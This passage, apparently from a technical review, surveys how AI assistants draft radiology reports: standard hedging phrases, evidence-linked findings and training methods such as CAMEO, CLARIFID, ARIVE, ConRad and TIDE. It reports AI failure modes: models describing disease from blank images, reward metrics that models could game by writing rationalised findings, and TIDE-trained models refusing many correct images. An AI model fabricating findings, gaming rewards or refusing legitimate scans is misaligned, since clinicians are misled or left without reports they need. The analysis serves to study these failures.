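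The design would also have the assistant draft the impression from findings that a radiologist has confirmed or that have linked evidence, and a consistency checker would flag any unsupported conclusion. Waiting for the radiologist's confirmation is safer, because a wrong outline from an AI model would also count as linked evidence. If the radiologist rejected the opacity before the impression was drafted, the assistant would have no basis for writing "pneumonia". However, waiting adds a stop in the middle of the report, which may be hard to justify for a simple X-ray.

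### Statements that something is absent

A negative finding such as "no pneumothorax" can't be outlined on the image the way an opacity can. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* therefore allows negative findings to be supported by the logic of the template, completion of the reporting steps, a person's review, or a consistency check. Of these, only the review could involve someone looking at the image. A template can insert "no rib fracture" into every report, and a consistency check would pass the sentence as long as nothing else in the report mentioned a fracture.

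Developers can often do better by recording which part of the image the assistant examined. On a standing patient's X-ray, for example, "no pleural effusion seen" could link to the bottom corners of the lungs. A radiologist could then check whether the image includes those corners and whether they are sharp. For a negative finding that covers the whole image, the record could include the software version, confirmation that this version checks for the abnormality, and its sensitivity. In a consultation draft, the Royal College of Radiologists already asks for much of this information from image-analysis software.

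If the assistant doesn't check for rib fractures, the draft should say "ribs not assessed" or leave the ribs out. Software that converts dictation into data also has to preserve negation, because losing a "no" turns "no mass" into "mass". The Xylemed design therefore keeps negations visible and editable until the radiologist signs.

### Standard phrase lists

A hospital can reduce the ambiguity of hedges by agreeing on a few phrases and what each one means. Panicek and Hricak (2016), in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe a list that Memorial Sloan Kettering developed in 2009 and prints in each radiology report, so the reader doesn't have to guess or remember the meanings. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (2026) reports a similar list for cancer imaging, agreed by a panel from several specialties:

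| Probability | Memorial Sloan Kettering | LELEX |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | Consistent with | Consistent with |
| About 75% | Suspicious for, probable | Suggestive of |
| About 50% | Possible | Possible |
| About 25% | Less likely | Less likely (below 25%) |
| Below 10% | Unlikely | |

Memorial Sloan Kettering's radiologists adopted their list of standard phrases. In 254 prostate MRI reports from before the change, they used 38 terms for the likelihood that a cancer had grown through the capsule around the prostate. In 211 reports from after the change, they used the standard phrases 85% of the time. The phrases separated patients with and without this growth with an AUROC of 0.85, which is similar to earlier results for prostate MRI. The list made the wording more uniform, but there is no sign that it made the readings more accurate.

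According to da Silva and colleagues, the New York hospital introduced its list gradually over five years. In their survey in São Paulo, 86% of referring physicians and 68% of radiologists fully supported a standard list. Most of the other radiologists were willing to use one when they thought it made sense.

LELEX also standardizes words for change and number. Its eight comparison terms range from "disappearance" to "new", and an assistant should use them only when it has the earlier scan. "Few" means one to five lesions and "multiple" means more than six, which leaves no word for exactly six. Developers should check a word list for such gaps before programming it into an assistant, because software won't handle them as sensibly as a radiologist would.

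The CT appendicitis study suggests that a shared scale could reduce the number of indeterminate reports. Two radiologists reread the text and judged whether the original radiologist had meant to express a certainty of appendicitis below 10%, between 10% and 90%, or above 90%. They moved 33 of the 152 indeterminate reports to negative and none to positive, which cut the indeterminate share from 15.5% to 12.0%. Reports they disagreed about stayed indeterminate.

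Some of the reduction may come from how another radiologist had first sorted the reports. That radiologist had instructions to choose "indeterminate" whenever the language was unclear, and to count "likely" as positive but "probable" as indeterminate. Many doctors would treat those two words as synonyms, which is a good reason for a printed list.

*Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* also tested whether a rule could replace the radiologist's judgment by assigning a level of certainty from the width of the appendix and three signs of inflammation. The rule put 46.1% of the cases in the two middle levels with a 6 mm cutoff for the width, and 27.9% with a 7 mm cutoff. It counted any sign that a report didn't mention as absent, so it may have worked with incomplete information. Still, a developer probably can't calculate a good hedge from a short checklist of observations.

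### Checking what the phrases mean in practice

Even when a printed list defines "likely" for doctors, findings that a radiologist calls "likely" may turn out to be true more or less often than the definition implies. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, using 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, with the CT report as the reference. They treated each phrase as a range of probabilities, estimated from a survey of radiologists. Peiqi Wang told MIT News that a person who calls an event "likely" isn't necessarily thinking of exactly 75%.

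The radiologists tended to be underconfident with words such as "possibly" and overconfident with words such as "likely". Wang and colleagues calculated which substitutions would bring the wording closer to the CT results. For edema, their method would replace some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may". For atelectasis, where the radiologists were underconfident, it would replace some uses of "absent" with "may".

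These suggestions apply to one hospital. A small language model extracted the findings from the reports, and it was somewhat less accurate on the CT reports. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether radiologists could change their habits to follow the suggestions. An AI assistant is easier to correct than a radiologist, because software can make the substitutions automatically once a hospital has enough outcomes to calculate them.

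Wang and colleagues also compared numbers with phrases in language models. They had models answer general questions and state their confidence either as a probability or by choosing a phrase from a fixed list of 12. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Science questions: number | Science questions: phrase | Common misconceptions: number | Common misconceptions: phrase |
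|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 7 | 52 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 6 | 42 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 | 17 | 50 | 28 |

The phrases did better in every comparison. The models tested date from 2024 and weren't reading medical images, so a developer should repeat the test on the assistant itself. If the result holds, the assistant could choose a phrase from the hospital's list, and the software could print the corresponding percentage beside it.

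### How language models ranked 42 hedges

A short list can't interpret the many hedges in existing reports, which developers need to do before using those reports for training or testing. For Lunguage++, Rabaey and colleagues built a scale that assigns a probability to each hedged finding:

1. **Collect the phrases.** A language model picked out the words that expressed doubt about each of the 2,066 hedged findings. The team kept the 42 phrases that appeared at least ten times. The most common were "or" (373 times), "likely" (239) and "may" (215).
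2. **Compare them in pairs.** The 42 phrases form 861 pairs. For each pair, the team drew ten pairs of example sentences and hid the name of the finding. Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude and MedGemma each chose the sentence that sounded more certain that the finding was present, which made 34,440 comparisons in all.
3. **Turn the results into scores.** The team used TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games. Every phrase starts with a score, called μ, of 25. A phrase gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it loses one, and unexpected results change the scores more. "Less likely" finished last with 7.07 and "most likely" finished first with 43.44.
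4. **Place each sentence on the scale.** The models compared each of the 2,066 original sentences with example sentences for phrases of similar strength until its rank settled. This step takes the context into account, so "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" can receive different scores.
5. **Convert the scores into probabilities.** Two radiologists each read ten example sentences for the lowest phrase and ten for the highest, and estimated the probability that the finding was present. Their averages were 0.170 and 0.839, and the team fitted a curve through those two points.

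The formula for the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089(μ − 24.89)))

For "less likely", μ − 24.89 is −17.82. Multiplying by −0.089 gives 1.586, and e^1.586 is about 4.88, so p = 1/5.88 = 0.170. For "most likely", μ − 24.89 is 18.55, so the exponent is −1.651. Since e^−1.651 is about 0.192, p = 1/1.192 = 0.839.

These results match the radiologists' estimates because the team chose the two constants to make them match, so the match doesn't test the scale. The estimates came from only two radiologists, although doctors are known to differ widely on what such phrases mean, and covered only the two ends of the scale. The 40 phrases in the middle get their probabilities from the shape of the curve. TrueSkill scores also reflect how consistently one phrase beats another, and the models might consistently rank two phrases in the same order even if doctors thought they differed by only a few percentage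 points.

The order of the phrases has better support. Two radiologists and four other doctors compared 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking on 78% of them on average, with individuals ranging from 66% to 86%. Guessing would give 50%. But neither the order nor the probabilities have been compared with patients' final diagnoses, so 0.839 estimates what "most likely" conveys and may not match how often a diagnosis described that way is correct.

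The scale also has no phrase strong enough for a nearly certain finding. An assistant that is 90% sure would need a phrase that scores about 49.6, but the highest score is 43.44. For such findings, a percentage may be clearer than any of these hedges.

### One hedge for the image and another for the diagnosis

Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, give an example of a sentence with two levels of certainty: "consistent with a periampullary lesion, possibly originating from the pancreatic head". The radiologist is confident there is a lesion near where the bile duct meets the intestine, but unsure where it started. Moving "possibly" to the beginning would cast doubt on the lesion too.

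The same applies to the patient with a cough and a fever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant is 90% sure from the image that the opacity is consolidation. If it is, the probability of pneumonia is 0.6. If it isn't, the probability is 0.05. The overall probability of pneumonia is then:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545

Now the assistant learns about the fever, which raises the 0.6 to 0.8:

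0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

On Memorial Sloan Kettering's list, pneumonia has moved from "possible" to "probable". The assistant is still 90% sure of the consolidation, because the fever isn't visible on the X-ray. With separate hedges, a doctor can also see what to change when new information arrives:

| Situation | Consolidation | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.9 | 0.545 |
| Image and fever | 0.9 | 0.725 |
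| The fever turns out to be a charting error | 0.9 | 0.545 |
| Fever, and a radiologist confirms the consolidation | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fever, and a radiologist rules the consolidation out | 0 | 0.05 |

The calculation assumes that the history doesn't change how the assistant reads the image and, for simplicity, leaves the 0.05 unchanged. Strictly, the fever should change both numbers. A fever makes pneumonia more likely, and pneumonia often causes consolidation, so the fever is also weak evidence that a doubtful shadow is consolidation. If the fever depends only on whether the patient has pneumonia, the full calculation gives about 0.94 for consolidation and 0.76 for pneumonia.

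Those are better estimates for this patient, but 0.94 is no longer based on the image alone. A doctor who saw 0.94 under findings and then took the fever into account would count the fever twice. The findings should therefore keep the 0.9, while the impression can use all the evidence and list that evidence.

### Whether to read the image before the history

An assistant that receives the X-ray and the referral together may let the word "fever" influence what it reports seeing, and its wording won't reveal this. Telling it to ignore the history is less dependable than withholding the history until the observations are on record. A developer could organize the work like this:

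1. The assistant receives the image, the type of exam and the patient's position. It writes its observations with their certainties, and the software saves them.
2. The assistant receives the history and any earlier scans. It adds context statements and inferences.
3. If the history gives it a reason to look again, the assistant may add or revise an observation. The software keeps both versions and marks the change for the radiologist.

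A good reason to give the history first is that a radiologist who knows a patient has pain over one rib will look harder at that rib and may find a faint fracture. However, in the 1997 experiment that Brady cites, clinical information raised radiologists' accuracy by only three percentage points, and in the 2012 study of children's X-rays it had no substantial effect on agreement. A small average gain could still include a few important findings, so the third step allows a second look.

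On a second look, the assistant is also most likely to find what the referral led it to expect. If the assistant reports "subtle consolidation" only after reading about the fever, the radiologist should know that. The finding may be real, but it needs a more careful check than one the assistant reported from the image alone.

The Xylemed design starts with the order, the clinical context, the images and the earlier exams, partly because the software needs the reason for the exam to choose a template. A separate program could choose the template and pass only the template to the assistant. But the template can also reveal the patient's history, as in the paper's example of a template for "lung cancer follow-up CT". For such exams, the first reading would need a more general template.

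### A bad draft and its rewrite

Suppose the assistant has today's X-ray, last year's X-ray and the referral, and produces this draft:

> **Findings:** New right lower lobe pneumonia cannot be excluded. No pleural effusion. No rib fracture.
>
> **Impression:** Findings may possibly represent infection, probably bacterial. Clinical correlation advised.

The findings contain a diagnosis but don't describe the opacity. "Cannot be excluded" is too vague to guide the doctor, and "may possibly" uses two hedges where one would do. "Probably bacterial" sounds more certain than the wording about the infection it depends on. The last sentence is a blanket phrase that the British standards discourage.

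With the probabilities from the example above, rounded to the nearest level on the phrase list where possible, the draft could read:

> **History:** Cough and fever (referral).
>
> **Comparison:** Chest X-ray from last year.
>
> **Findings:** There is an opacity in the right lower lung that was not present last year. It is very likely consolidation (about 90%). No pleural effusion is seen. The ribs were not assessed.
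>
> **Impression:** Pneumonia is probable (about 75%), given the consolidation and the reported fever. Without the fever, it would be possible (about 50%). The X-ray can't show whether the cause is bacterial or viral.

The opacity has no hedge because the assistant has no real doubt about it. The consolidation and the pneumonia each have their own hedge, and the percentage is there because no standard phrase means 90%. The doctor can also see that the temperature is worth rechecking, which is more useful than a general request for clinical correlation.

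The rewrite is more than twice as long as the original. A department that wants shorter reports could drop the sentence that begins "Without the fever", since the sentence before it already names the fever as part of the basis. It could also leave out the comment about bacteria and viruses unless the referring doctor asked about this.

### The cost of hedging too much

Unnecessary hedges can lead to extra tests for patients, though a developer might be tempted to have the assistant hedge everything because a hedged statement is harder to prove wrong. Zafar and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after "benign cyst". If those figures held for 100 patients with harmless cysts, the longer phrase would lead to 73 more scans.

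Zafar and colleagues also cite research from a children's emergency department, where patients with uncertain ultrasound reports had more CT scans and longer stays. Zafar and colleagues attribute this to the wording, but difficult cases probably lead to both uncertain reports and more tests. The appendicitis study has the same problem. After the rereading, 61.3% of patients with indeterminate reports had surgery for suspected appendicitis, compared with 3.1% of those with negative reports. Many of the indeterminate scans showed signs of inflammation, so surgeons had reasons to operate apart from the wording.

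The 33 reports that changed category better show how much the wording could have mattered. They ended up in the negative group, where 16 of 512 patients had surgery. Even if all 16 were among the patients with these 33 needlessly vague reports, fewer than half of those patients had surgery.

Training can reduce hedging. At a hospital in Karachi, Zafar and colleagues counted about two certainty phrases per report in 40 reports from before a teaching session, and about one per report in 50 from after it. They didn't compare the reports with the patients' final diagnoses, so the radiologists may have become clearer, or they may have started to sound more certain than they should. A developer who rewarded an assistant for using fewer hedges would have the same trouble telling clarity from overconfidence.

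Removing a hedge also carries a risk. Of the 33 patients whose appendicitis reports changed from indeterminate to negative, one did have appendicitis. Clearer wording would have given 32 patients a correct negative report and falsely reassured the other. A hospital might accept that risk for appendicitis if patients know to come back when the pain gets worse, but still want the assistant to mention a 3% chance of a collapsed lung in a patient about to board a plane.

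## Training an assistant to keep observation and inference apart

A clear layout helps little if the model has learned from its training reports to write "pneumonia" whenever an X-ray shows an opacity. Developers can change the reports the model learns from, the order in which it writes, how it learns to express doubt, and how it responds to a missing or wrong image.

### Cleaning the target reports

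Some developers already delete comparisons with earlier scans from the target, the text that a model learns to produce for a given image. *Beyond Report Imitation* applies the same idea to every statement in a report. Its system, CAMEO, writes ultrasound reports from two saved pictures per patient, although the original reports drew on the whole moving scan.

CAMEO's developers split each original report into points that state one clinical fact each. Two verifiers, both AI models, then label every point independently and name the picture that supports it. An arbiter settles their disagreements, and the label determines how the point enters training:

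| Label | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| Visible | To state the point |
| Partial | To state it with a qualification |
| Unsupported | To reject the point, or decline to confirm it |
| Excluded | Nothing, because the developers leave the point out |

If a developer applied these labels to the chest X-ray of the patient with a cough and a fever, "opacity" would be labeled visible and "pneumonia" at most partial. Without last year's X-ray, "new" would be labeled unsupported. The labels therefore nearly separate observations from other statements, but they don't distinguish inferences from context statements.

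A radiologist checked the AI labels using only the saved pictures and the separate points, and agreed with them 78.9% of the time across 301 annotations, counting partial support as support. The radiologist also judged that the pictures didn't support 25.2% of the scorable points in the original reports, so ordinary training would teach the model to state things it couldn't see.

Together, those two figures make the AI labels look less impressive. If the 25.2% also applies to the 301 annotations, a program that labeled every point as supported would agree with the radiologist 74.8% of the time. Its F1 score would be 85.6%, slightly above the AI labels' 84.8%. Because there was only one radiologist, it's also unclear how much of the disagreement came from verifier errors. A developer who copies this method should have radiologists check a sample of the points that the verifiers reject, as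 well as those they accept.

The cleaned points also provide training questions, such as whether a point is visible and which picture shows it. In the last stage, CAMEO learns from 21,869 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Some rejected responses overreach, for example by drawing a conclusion that the pictures don't justify. Others omit a visible lesion or fall back on a stock phrase. Without this second kind, a model could learn that reporting almost nothing is safest.

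Before this last stage, the model reported no definite lesion in one breast examination, missing a visible nodule in the left armpit. Afterward, it described the nodule, its clear boundary and its location.

The developers scored several versions from 0 to 100, giving 40% of the weight to omissions, 35% to wrong statements and 25% to unsupported additions:

| Training | Clinical score |
|---|---|
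| Ultrasound basics only | 55.7 |
| Basics, then original reports | 61.3 |
| Basics, then cleaned reports | 63.0 |
| Basics, then cleaned reports and questions about both pictures | 71.4 |
| The same, then preference pairs | 74.2 |

Cleaning the reports added less than two points by itself. The questions, which give the model practice in linking statements to pictures, appear to have contributed much more. The preference pairs raised the score for omissions from 52.6 to 56.4, but the score for unsupported additions only from 90.2 to 90.5. So they mainly taught the model to report more of what was visible, and did little to reduce unsupported additions, which were already uncommon by this measure.

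The score uses the same cleaned evidence as the training, so it favors CAMEO. As a more independent test, a blinded radiologist rated reports for 30 cases on a scale of 1 to 5. CAMEO averaged 3.57, and the version trained on original reports averaged 2.73. CAMEO's report was rated higher in 22 cases and lower in five. The ratings support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain came from cleaning.

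Cleaning the training reports may remove statements that are true and useful even though the saved images don't support them. If the assistant then omits such a statement, the doctor who performed the scan has to add it.

### Writing the findings first

After improving the training targets, a developer can control the order in which the assistant writes. In *CLARIFID*, Lee, Yoon and Lim (2025) trained a chest X-ray model on reports with a marker between the sentences of the findings and another before the impression. When the model writes a report, the software blocks the impression until the findings contain a set number of sentence markers, ten in the main tests.

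Reinforcement learning then rewards only the impression. A program called CheXbert labels the model's impression and the radiologist's for 14 categories, such as edema and pneumonia, and the reward is the F1 score between the two sets of labels. A penalty keeps the model's wording close to its earlier style. Lee and colleagues expected the findings to improve as well, since they are steps toward the impression. In the final version, the model writes eight drafts and a second model picks one.

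| Version | Findings F1 | Impression F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.493 | 0.416 |
| With the reward for the impression | 0.507 | 0.479 |
| With longer findings required first | 0.525 | 0.487 |
| With the best of eight drafts | 0.530 | 0.496 |

Most of the improvement in the impression came from the reward, and requiring longer findings added less than 0.01. Processing time rose from 0.9 seconds per examination to 6.4 with the required findings and 13.4 with eight drafts. No radiologist reviewed the reports.

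Writing the findings first makes them available to the model when it writes the impression, but doesn't make the impression depend on them. The model can still use the image, so it may infer "pneumonia" directly from the pixels without using the findings.

An experiment that varied the required length suggests that the impression depends only weakly on the written findings. When two sentence markers were required instead of ten, the F1 score for the findings fell by about half, from 0.525 to 0.265, while the score for the impression fell much less, from 0.487 to 0.406. If the impression had relied mainly on the written findings, removing so much of their content should have lowered its score more.

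Lee and colleagues also measured how often the categories marked positive in the impression were also positive in the findings. The average rose from 0.508 to 0.616 with reinforcement learning, above the radiologists' 0.569. However, a report scores zero if its impression contains no positive category. A model can therefore raise its average by naming diseases in more of its impressions, even if its findings don't support those diseases any better.

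The measure also penalizes reports that keep observation and inference apart. If the findings describe an "opacity" and the impression concludes "pneumonia", the two sections don't match, because CheXbert puts those words in different categories. A report that says "pneumonia" in both sections gets a perfect score. Using this measure as a reward could therefore teach the assistant to put diagnoses in the findings.

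*Aligning Findings with Diagnosis* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning to make the findings and the diagnosis consistent. Consistency is desirable, but a model can achieve it by choosing a diagnosis first and then describing whatever findings would support it. The findings would then be rationalizations, and a radiologist might find them more convincing than a diagnosis alone.

A stricter design would hide the image while the assistant writes the impression, so that it could draw only on the findings, the history and the model's general knowledge. The experts in Sim and colleagues' study judged that the findings alone are usually sufficient. However, any errors in the findings would carry over into the impression unchecked.

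### Inspecting each region before interpreting it

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* takes the opposite approach and gives the model more chances to examine the image. In its system, ARIVE, the model processes the whole chest X-ray and then selects a region, such as the left lung. The software crops that region from the image, encodes it and adds it to the model's input. The model interprets the region, then either selects another or writes the report.

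To teach this behavior, the developers built 159,416 worked examples from MIMIC-CXR. A language model rewrote each radiologist's report as step-by-step reasoning, and the developers inserted image regions from Chest ImaGenome, which marks 29 parts of the anatomy on MIMIC-CXR images. An average example has about 400 words and six regions. Because the language model started from the finished report, the examples show how someone could have reached the conclusion, which may not be how the radiologist reached it.

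After this training, reinforcement learning rewards the model for choosing the right regions and for accurate content in both the reasoning and the report. The table compares four versions. GREEN is a score from 0 to 1 that weighs correct findings against clinically significant errors, and the last column is an F1 score for agreement between the reasoning and the report, measured on a separate set of 142 abnormal X-rays:

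| Version | GREEN | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.335 | No reasoning |
| Reasoning in words | 0.314 | 0.728 |
| Reasoning with image regions | 0.320 | 0.894 |
| Reasoning with image regions, plus rewards | 0.360 | 0.887 |

Written reasoning made the reports slightly worse. Adding the regions recovered only part of the loss, although the reports then followed the reasoning much more closely. The model outperformed the reports-only version after the rewards were added, but the comparison doesn't include a reports-only model with similar rewards. A developer might therefore get much of the gain in accuracy without any visible reasoning.

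Identifying the right regions also didn't guarantee an accurate report. When the developers removed the reward for clinical content, the model's regions matched the reference regions better, but its reports became less accurate.

The visible reasoning lets a radiologist trace where a statement came from. Of 597 claims in ARIVE's reports, the reasoning fully supported 572, or 95.8%. This figure measures agreement between two texts by the same model, and both can be wrong. In one case, the model described the heart as mildly enlarged in its reasoning and repeated this in the report, while the radiologist's report mentioned no enlargement. The reasoning showed where the error began, but it also made the error look carefully considered.

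A radiologist reviewed 100 of ARIVE's reports twice, two weeks apart, and had the reasoning only the second time. The radiologist found significant errors in 8 reports the first time and 11 the second, and the median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The reasoning, the extra time or the second look could explain why the radiologist found errors in three more reports.

### Tying hedges to places in the image

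The training reports use hedges such as "may" without linking them to a place on the image. *CURV*, a system presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, is trained in three stages, according to the developers' slides (2025). In the first, the model learns to connect phrases that express uncertainty with marked regions of the X-ray. Later stages teach it to reason from the findings to the impression and then refine the result with several rewards.

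Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, use the same kind of data to trigger a second look. They pair regions from Chest ImaGenome with report phrases that contain words such as "may", "likely" or "cannot exclude". They then rewrite about 2,000 of CURV's reasoning examples. Where a sentence mentions one of these regions, they add a hedge, mark the region, and follow it with a short summary of what the second look showed.

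For the patient with a cough and a fever, such a model might write "there may be consolidation in the right lower lung", mark that area, and then confirm or withdraw the finding. It marks the area by referring to the relevant squares of the image in its text, so a developer can see which part of the image it reports examining.

A reward then encourages it to mark a region that fits what it writes. A separate model scores how well the marked part of the image matches the summary sentence. Almost any part of a chest X-ray will match a sentence about chest X-rays to some extent, so Chen and colleagues subtract the average score of random regions of the same size:

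reward = match(marked region, sentence) − average match(random regions, sentence)

As an invented example, suppose the marked region scores 0.42. If random regions average 0.40, the reward is only 0.02, because the sentence fits the whole image about equally well. If they average 0.25, the reward is 0.17.

On 3,858 test cases, reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the model took a second look. By the study's own standard, 35.0% of the cases needed one:

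| | Cases with a second look | Share of needed second looks taken |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.5% | 25.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 64.3% |

The first row is no better than chance, because a model that looked again at a random quarter of the cases would also catch about a quarter of those that needed it. After reinforcement learning, the model did better than chance, but judging from the figures, only about 44% of its second looks were needed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the precision and the placement of the regions remain limited.

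The system's reports improved, scoring 21.5 out of 100 on a RadGraph measure that compares their content with radiologists' reports, while CURV scored 19.5. The grounding reward raised a CheXbert F1 score from 13.0 to 14.0 but lowered precision from 26.1% to 18.0%, so a larger share of the reported findings lacked support in the reference.

The second look can be unreliable, even in an example that the study presents as a success. The radiologist's report describes a mildly enlarged heart and mild congestion. The model's reasoning adds a small mass on the left that may be a tumor. After looking again, the model writes that the appearance is not consistent with a tumor, then raises concern about lung cancer in the next sentence. None of this reached the final report, but a radiologist who read the reasoning would have had to deal with it.

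### Copying a hedge or measuring the model's own doubt

Both systems learn when to express doubt from radiologists' wording, as does any model trained on a scale like that of Rabaey and colleagues, which estimates how sure a writer sounded. But a radiologist's doubt isn't the same as the model's. Radiologists may hedge "pneumonia" because the disease is hard to confirm on an X-ray, and state "no pneumothorax" flatly because they can see the lung edge. A model that often misses small pneumothoraces would learn to deny them just as flatly, even though it should hedge most there.

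In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction and train a model to estimate its own accuracy. With their method, ConRad, the model adds a confidence score from 0 to 10 to either the whole report or each sentence. Another model checks whether the radiologist's report supports each sentence. The reward is ln(p) if the report supports the sentence and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

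This is a proper scoring rule, which means that the model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. Suppose that 70% of a certain kind of sentence are correct:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.76 |

Overstating its confidence lowers the model's reward on balance, because a confident error brings a large penalty. For whole reports, ConRad uses the GREEN score instead of a yes-or-no judgment. Only the confidence numbers affect the training, so the model can't earn a better reward by writing safer sentences.

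The gap between stated confidence and measured accuracy fell from 64 to 11 percentage points for whole reports, and from 44 to 24 points for single sentences. The remaining sentence-level gap matters more here because a radiologist needs to know which claim to check. Of 6,317 sentences, 53 received the maximum confidence of 10, and the radiologists' reports supported only about 64% of those 53. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking sentences, since the reports supported only 42% of sentences overall.

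Three raters also scored every sentence in 50 reports. ConRad's confidence was close to their ratings on average, with a gap of about 10 points, but it was much weaker at distinguishing good reports from bad ones, with a correlation of 0.27.

Asking the model for a confidence also lowered its GREEN score slightly, from 0.283 to about 0.25. The reward counts a statement as correct if it agrees with the radiologist's report. If the radiologist wrote "pneumonia" because of a fever that wasn't in the model's input, the reward treats "pneumonia" as true, and the model learns to be confident about an inference it couldn't have made from the image.

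### Confidence that doesn't depend on the image

A model's confidence can also be calibrated when it is based on the question alone. If the model correctly answers 90% of questions about heart size and 40% of questions about fractures, it can state those percentages as its confidence without using the patient's X-ray.

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, tested whether a model's confidence depends on the image. They kept the question and replaced the image with a real one that had a different correct answer. Among cases where the swap turned the model's answer from right to wrong, they counted how often its confidence fell. Unchanged confidence counted as half, so a model whose confidence ignored the image would score about 50%.

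They compared three kinds of confidence in two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma 1.5-4B:

| Source of the confidence | Qwen | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by a model rewarded only for its answers | 52% | 50% |
| Stated by models also rewarded for calibration (three methods) | 53–55% | 51–61% |
| Calculated from the model's internal activations | 78% | 82% |

Rewarding calibration made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but hardly more responsive to the image. It also tended to push confidence toward the ends of the scale, which leaves little room for intermediate probabilities such as a 60% chance of pneumonia.

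The last row comes from the study's own method, DualRead. It first trains the model to answer questions and then freezes it. Small additional networks use the model's activations just before and just after the answer, along with the activations for the image, to estimate the chance that the answer is right. The answers don't change. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out many commercial models.

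DualRead scored only 62% and 63% on the swap test with six image collections it hadn't trained on, and the results varied widely between runs. Xie and colleagues tested short answers, not reports, and didn't test ConRad, which trains only the confidence numbers and might behave differently. But their results are a good reason to run a swap test before printing any confidence number beside an observation.

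### Why ordinary training doesn't teach a model to decline

None of these methods prepares the assistant for an X-ray that never arrives. Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to two gaps in ordinary training.

The first concerns how little a model loses by ignoring the image. Training minimizes a loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that sees only the question. The difference between their losses is:

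I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

A is the answer, V is the image and Q is the question. H is the uncertainty about the answer, given the variables after the bar. The conditional mutual information, I(A;V|Q), is therefore how much the image reduces the uncertainty that remains once the question is known.

Suppose a model is trained to answer whether there is fluid around the lung, and the image always shows the answer. If half of the answers in the training data are "yes", the model loses 1 bit per question by ignoring the image, where a bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If 10% are "yes", it loses 0.47 bits, and if 1% are "yes", only 0.08. Many sentences in a radiology report are routine statements that a finding is absent, so a model can usually write them correctly without using the image.

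The second gap is that training includes no missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model would do with a blank image. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model responds to a blank image as if it had the picture that usually accompanies that kind of question. This would fit the tendency of mirages to describe disease, but the mathematics doesn't prove that models do this.

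### TIDE: training with blank and wrong images

TIDE, the training method that Ahmed and colleagues propose, has two stages, one for each gap:

1. The model sees a question with five candidate sets of images and learns to match it with the right one. Only the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model changes.
2. The model sees each question four times: with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. It learns to answer the first and decline the other three. Only small add-on components in the language model change.

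The second stage used 3,000 questions, which gave 12,000 examples. Ahmed and colleagues then tested 15 trained versions of ten models on 1,000 new questions. The share of blank and wrong images that led to a mirage fell from between 0.450 and 0.882 to between 0.029 and 0.181. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four training runs were:

| Image | What the model did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
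| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, but of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The training nearly eliminated mirages for blank images but helped much less with wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. It also made the model refuse more correct images. Across the four runs, the model wrongly declined 3.5% to 25% of the time, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false refusals. One version of InternVL3-8B, another model, declined 44% of the correct images.

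Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 chest X-rays at a hospital belong to the wrong patient, and that the rates in the table apply. Per 1,000 X-rays, TIDE would reduce mirages from about 1.9 to 1.2 but increase the number of good X-rays the assistant refused from about 26 to 147. Checking the patient's name and number in the image file makes more sense for catching these mix-ups. Software can also detect a blank image without a language model. TIDE is more useful as a backup for failures those checks miss, such as a photograph or a scan of the wrong body part.

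A developer can adjust the balance between false refusals and mirages after training by making the model less likely to start a refusal. In one run, this cut false refusals from 29% to 10%, with a mirage rate of 10%. Poor images remain a problem. As the researchers blurred correct images, a version trained with only the second stage declined up to 75% of them. This could be a nuisance with bedside X-rays, but it may be right when the image is too poor to read.

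### Which part of the training matters

The second stage produces most of the improvement. The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45% to 73%. The second stage alone lowered it to about 6% on a development set, as low as the two stages together. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model can't ignore the image and still minimize a certain contrast between images. But the first stage trains a different contrast, and when they tried the one in the proof, the mirage rate stayed near its original level. Their theory explains the problem well, but it doesn't explain why the training reduces mirages.

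Further tests on the development set varied the examples in the second stage:

| Training examples | Mirage rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% |
| Correct and blank images | 61.1% |
| Correct images, with some questions that no image could answer | 77.3% |
| Correct, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% |

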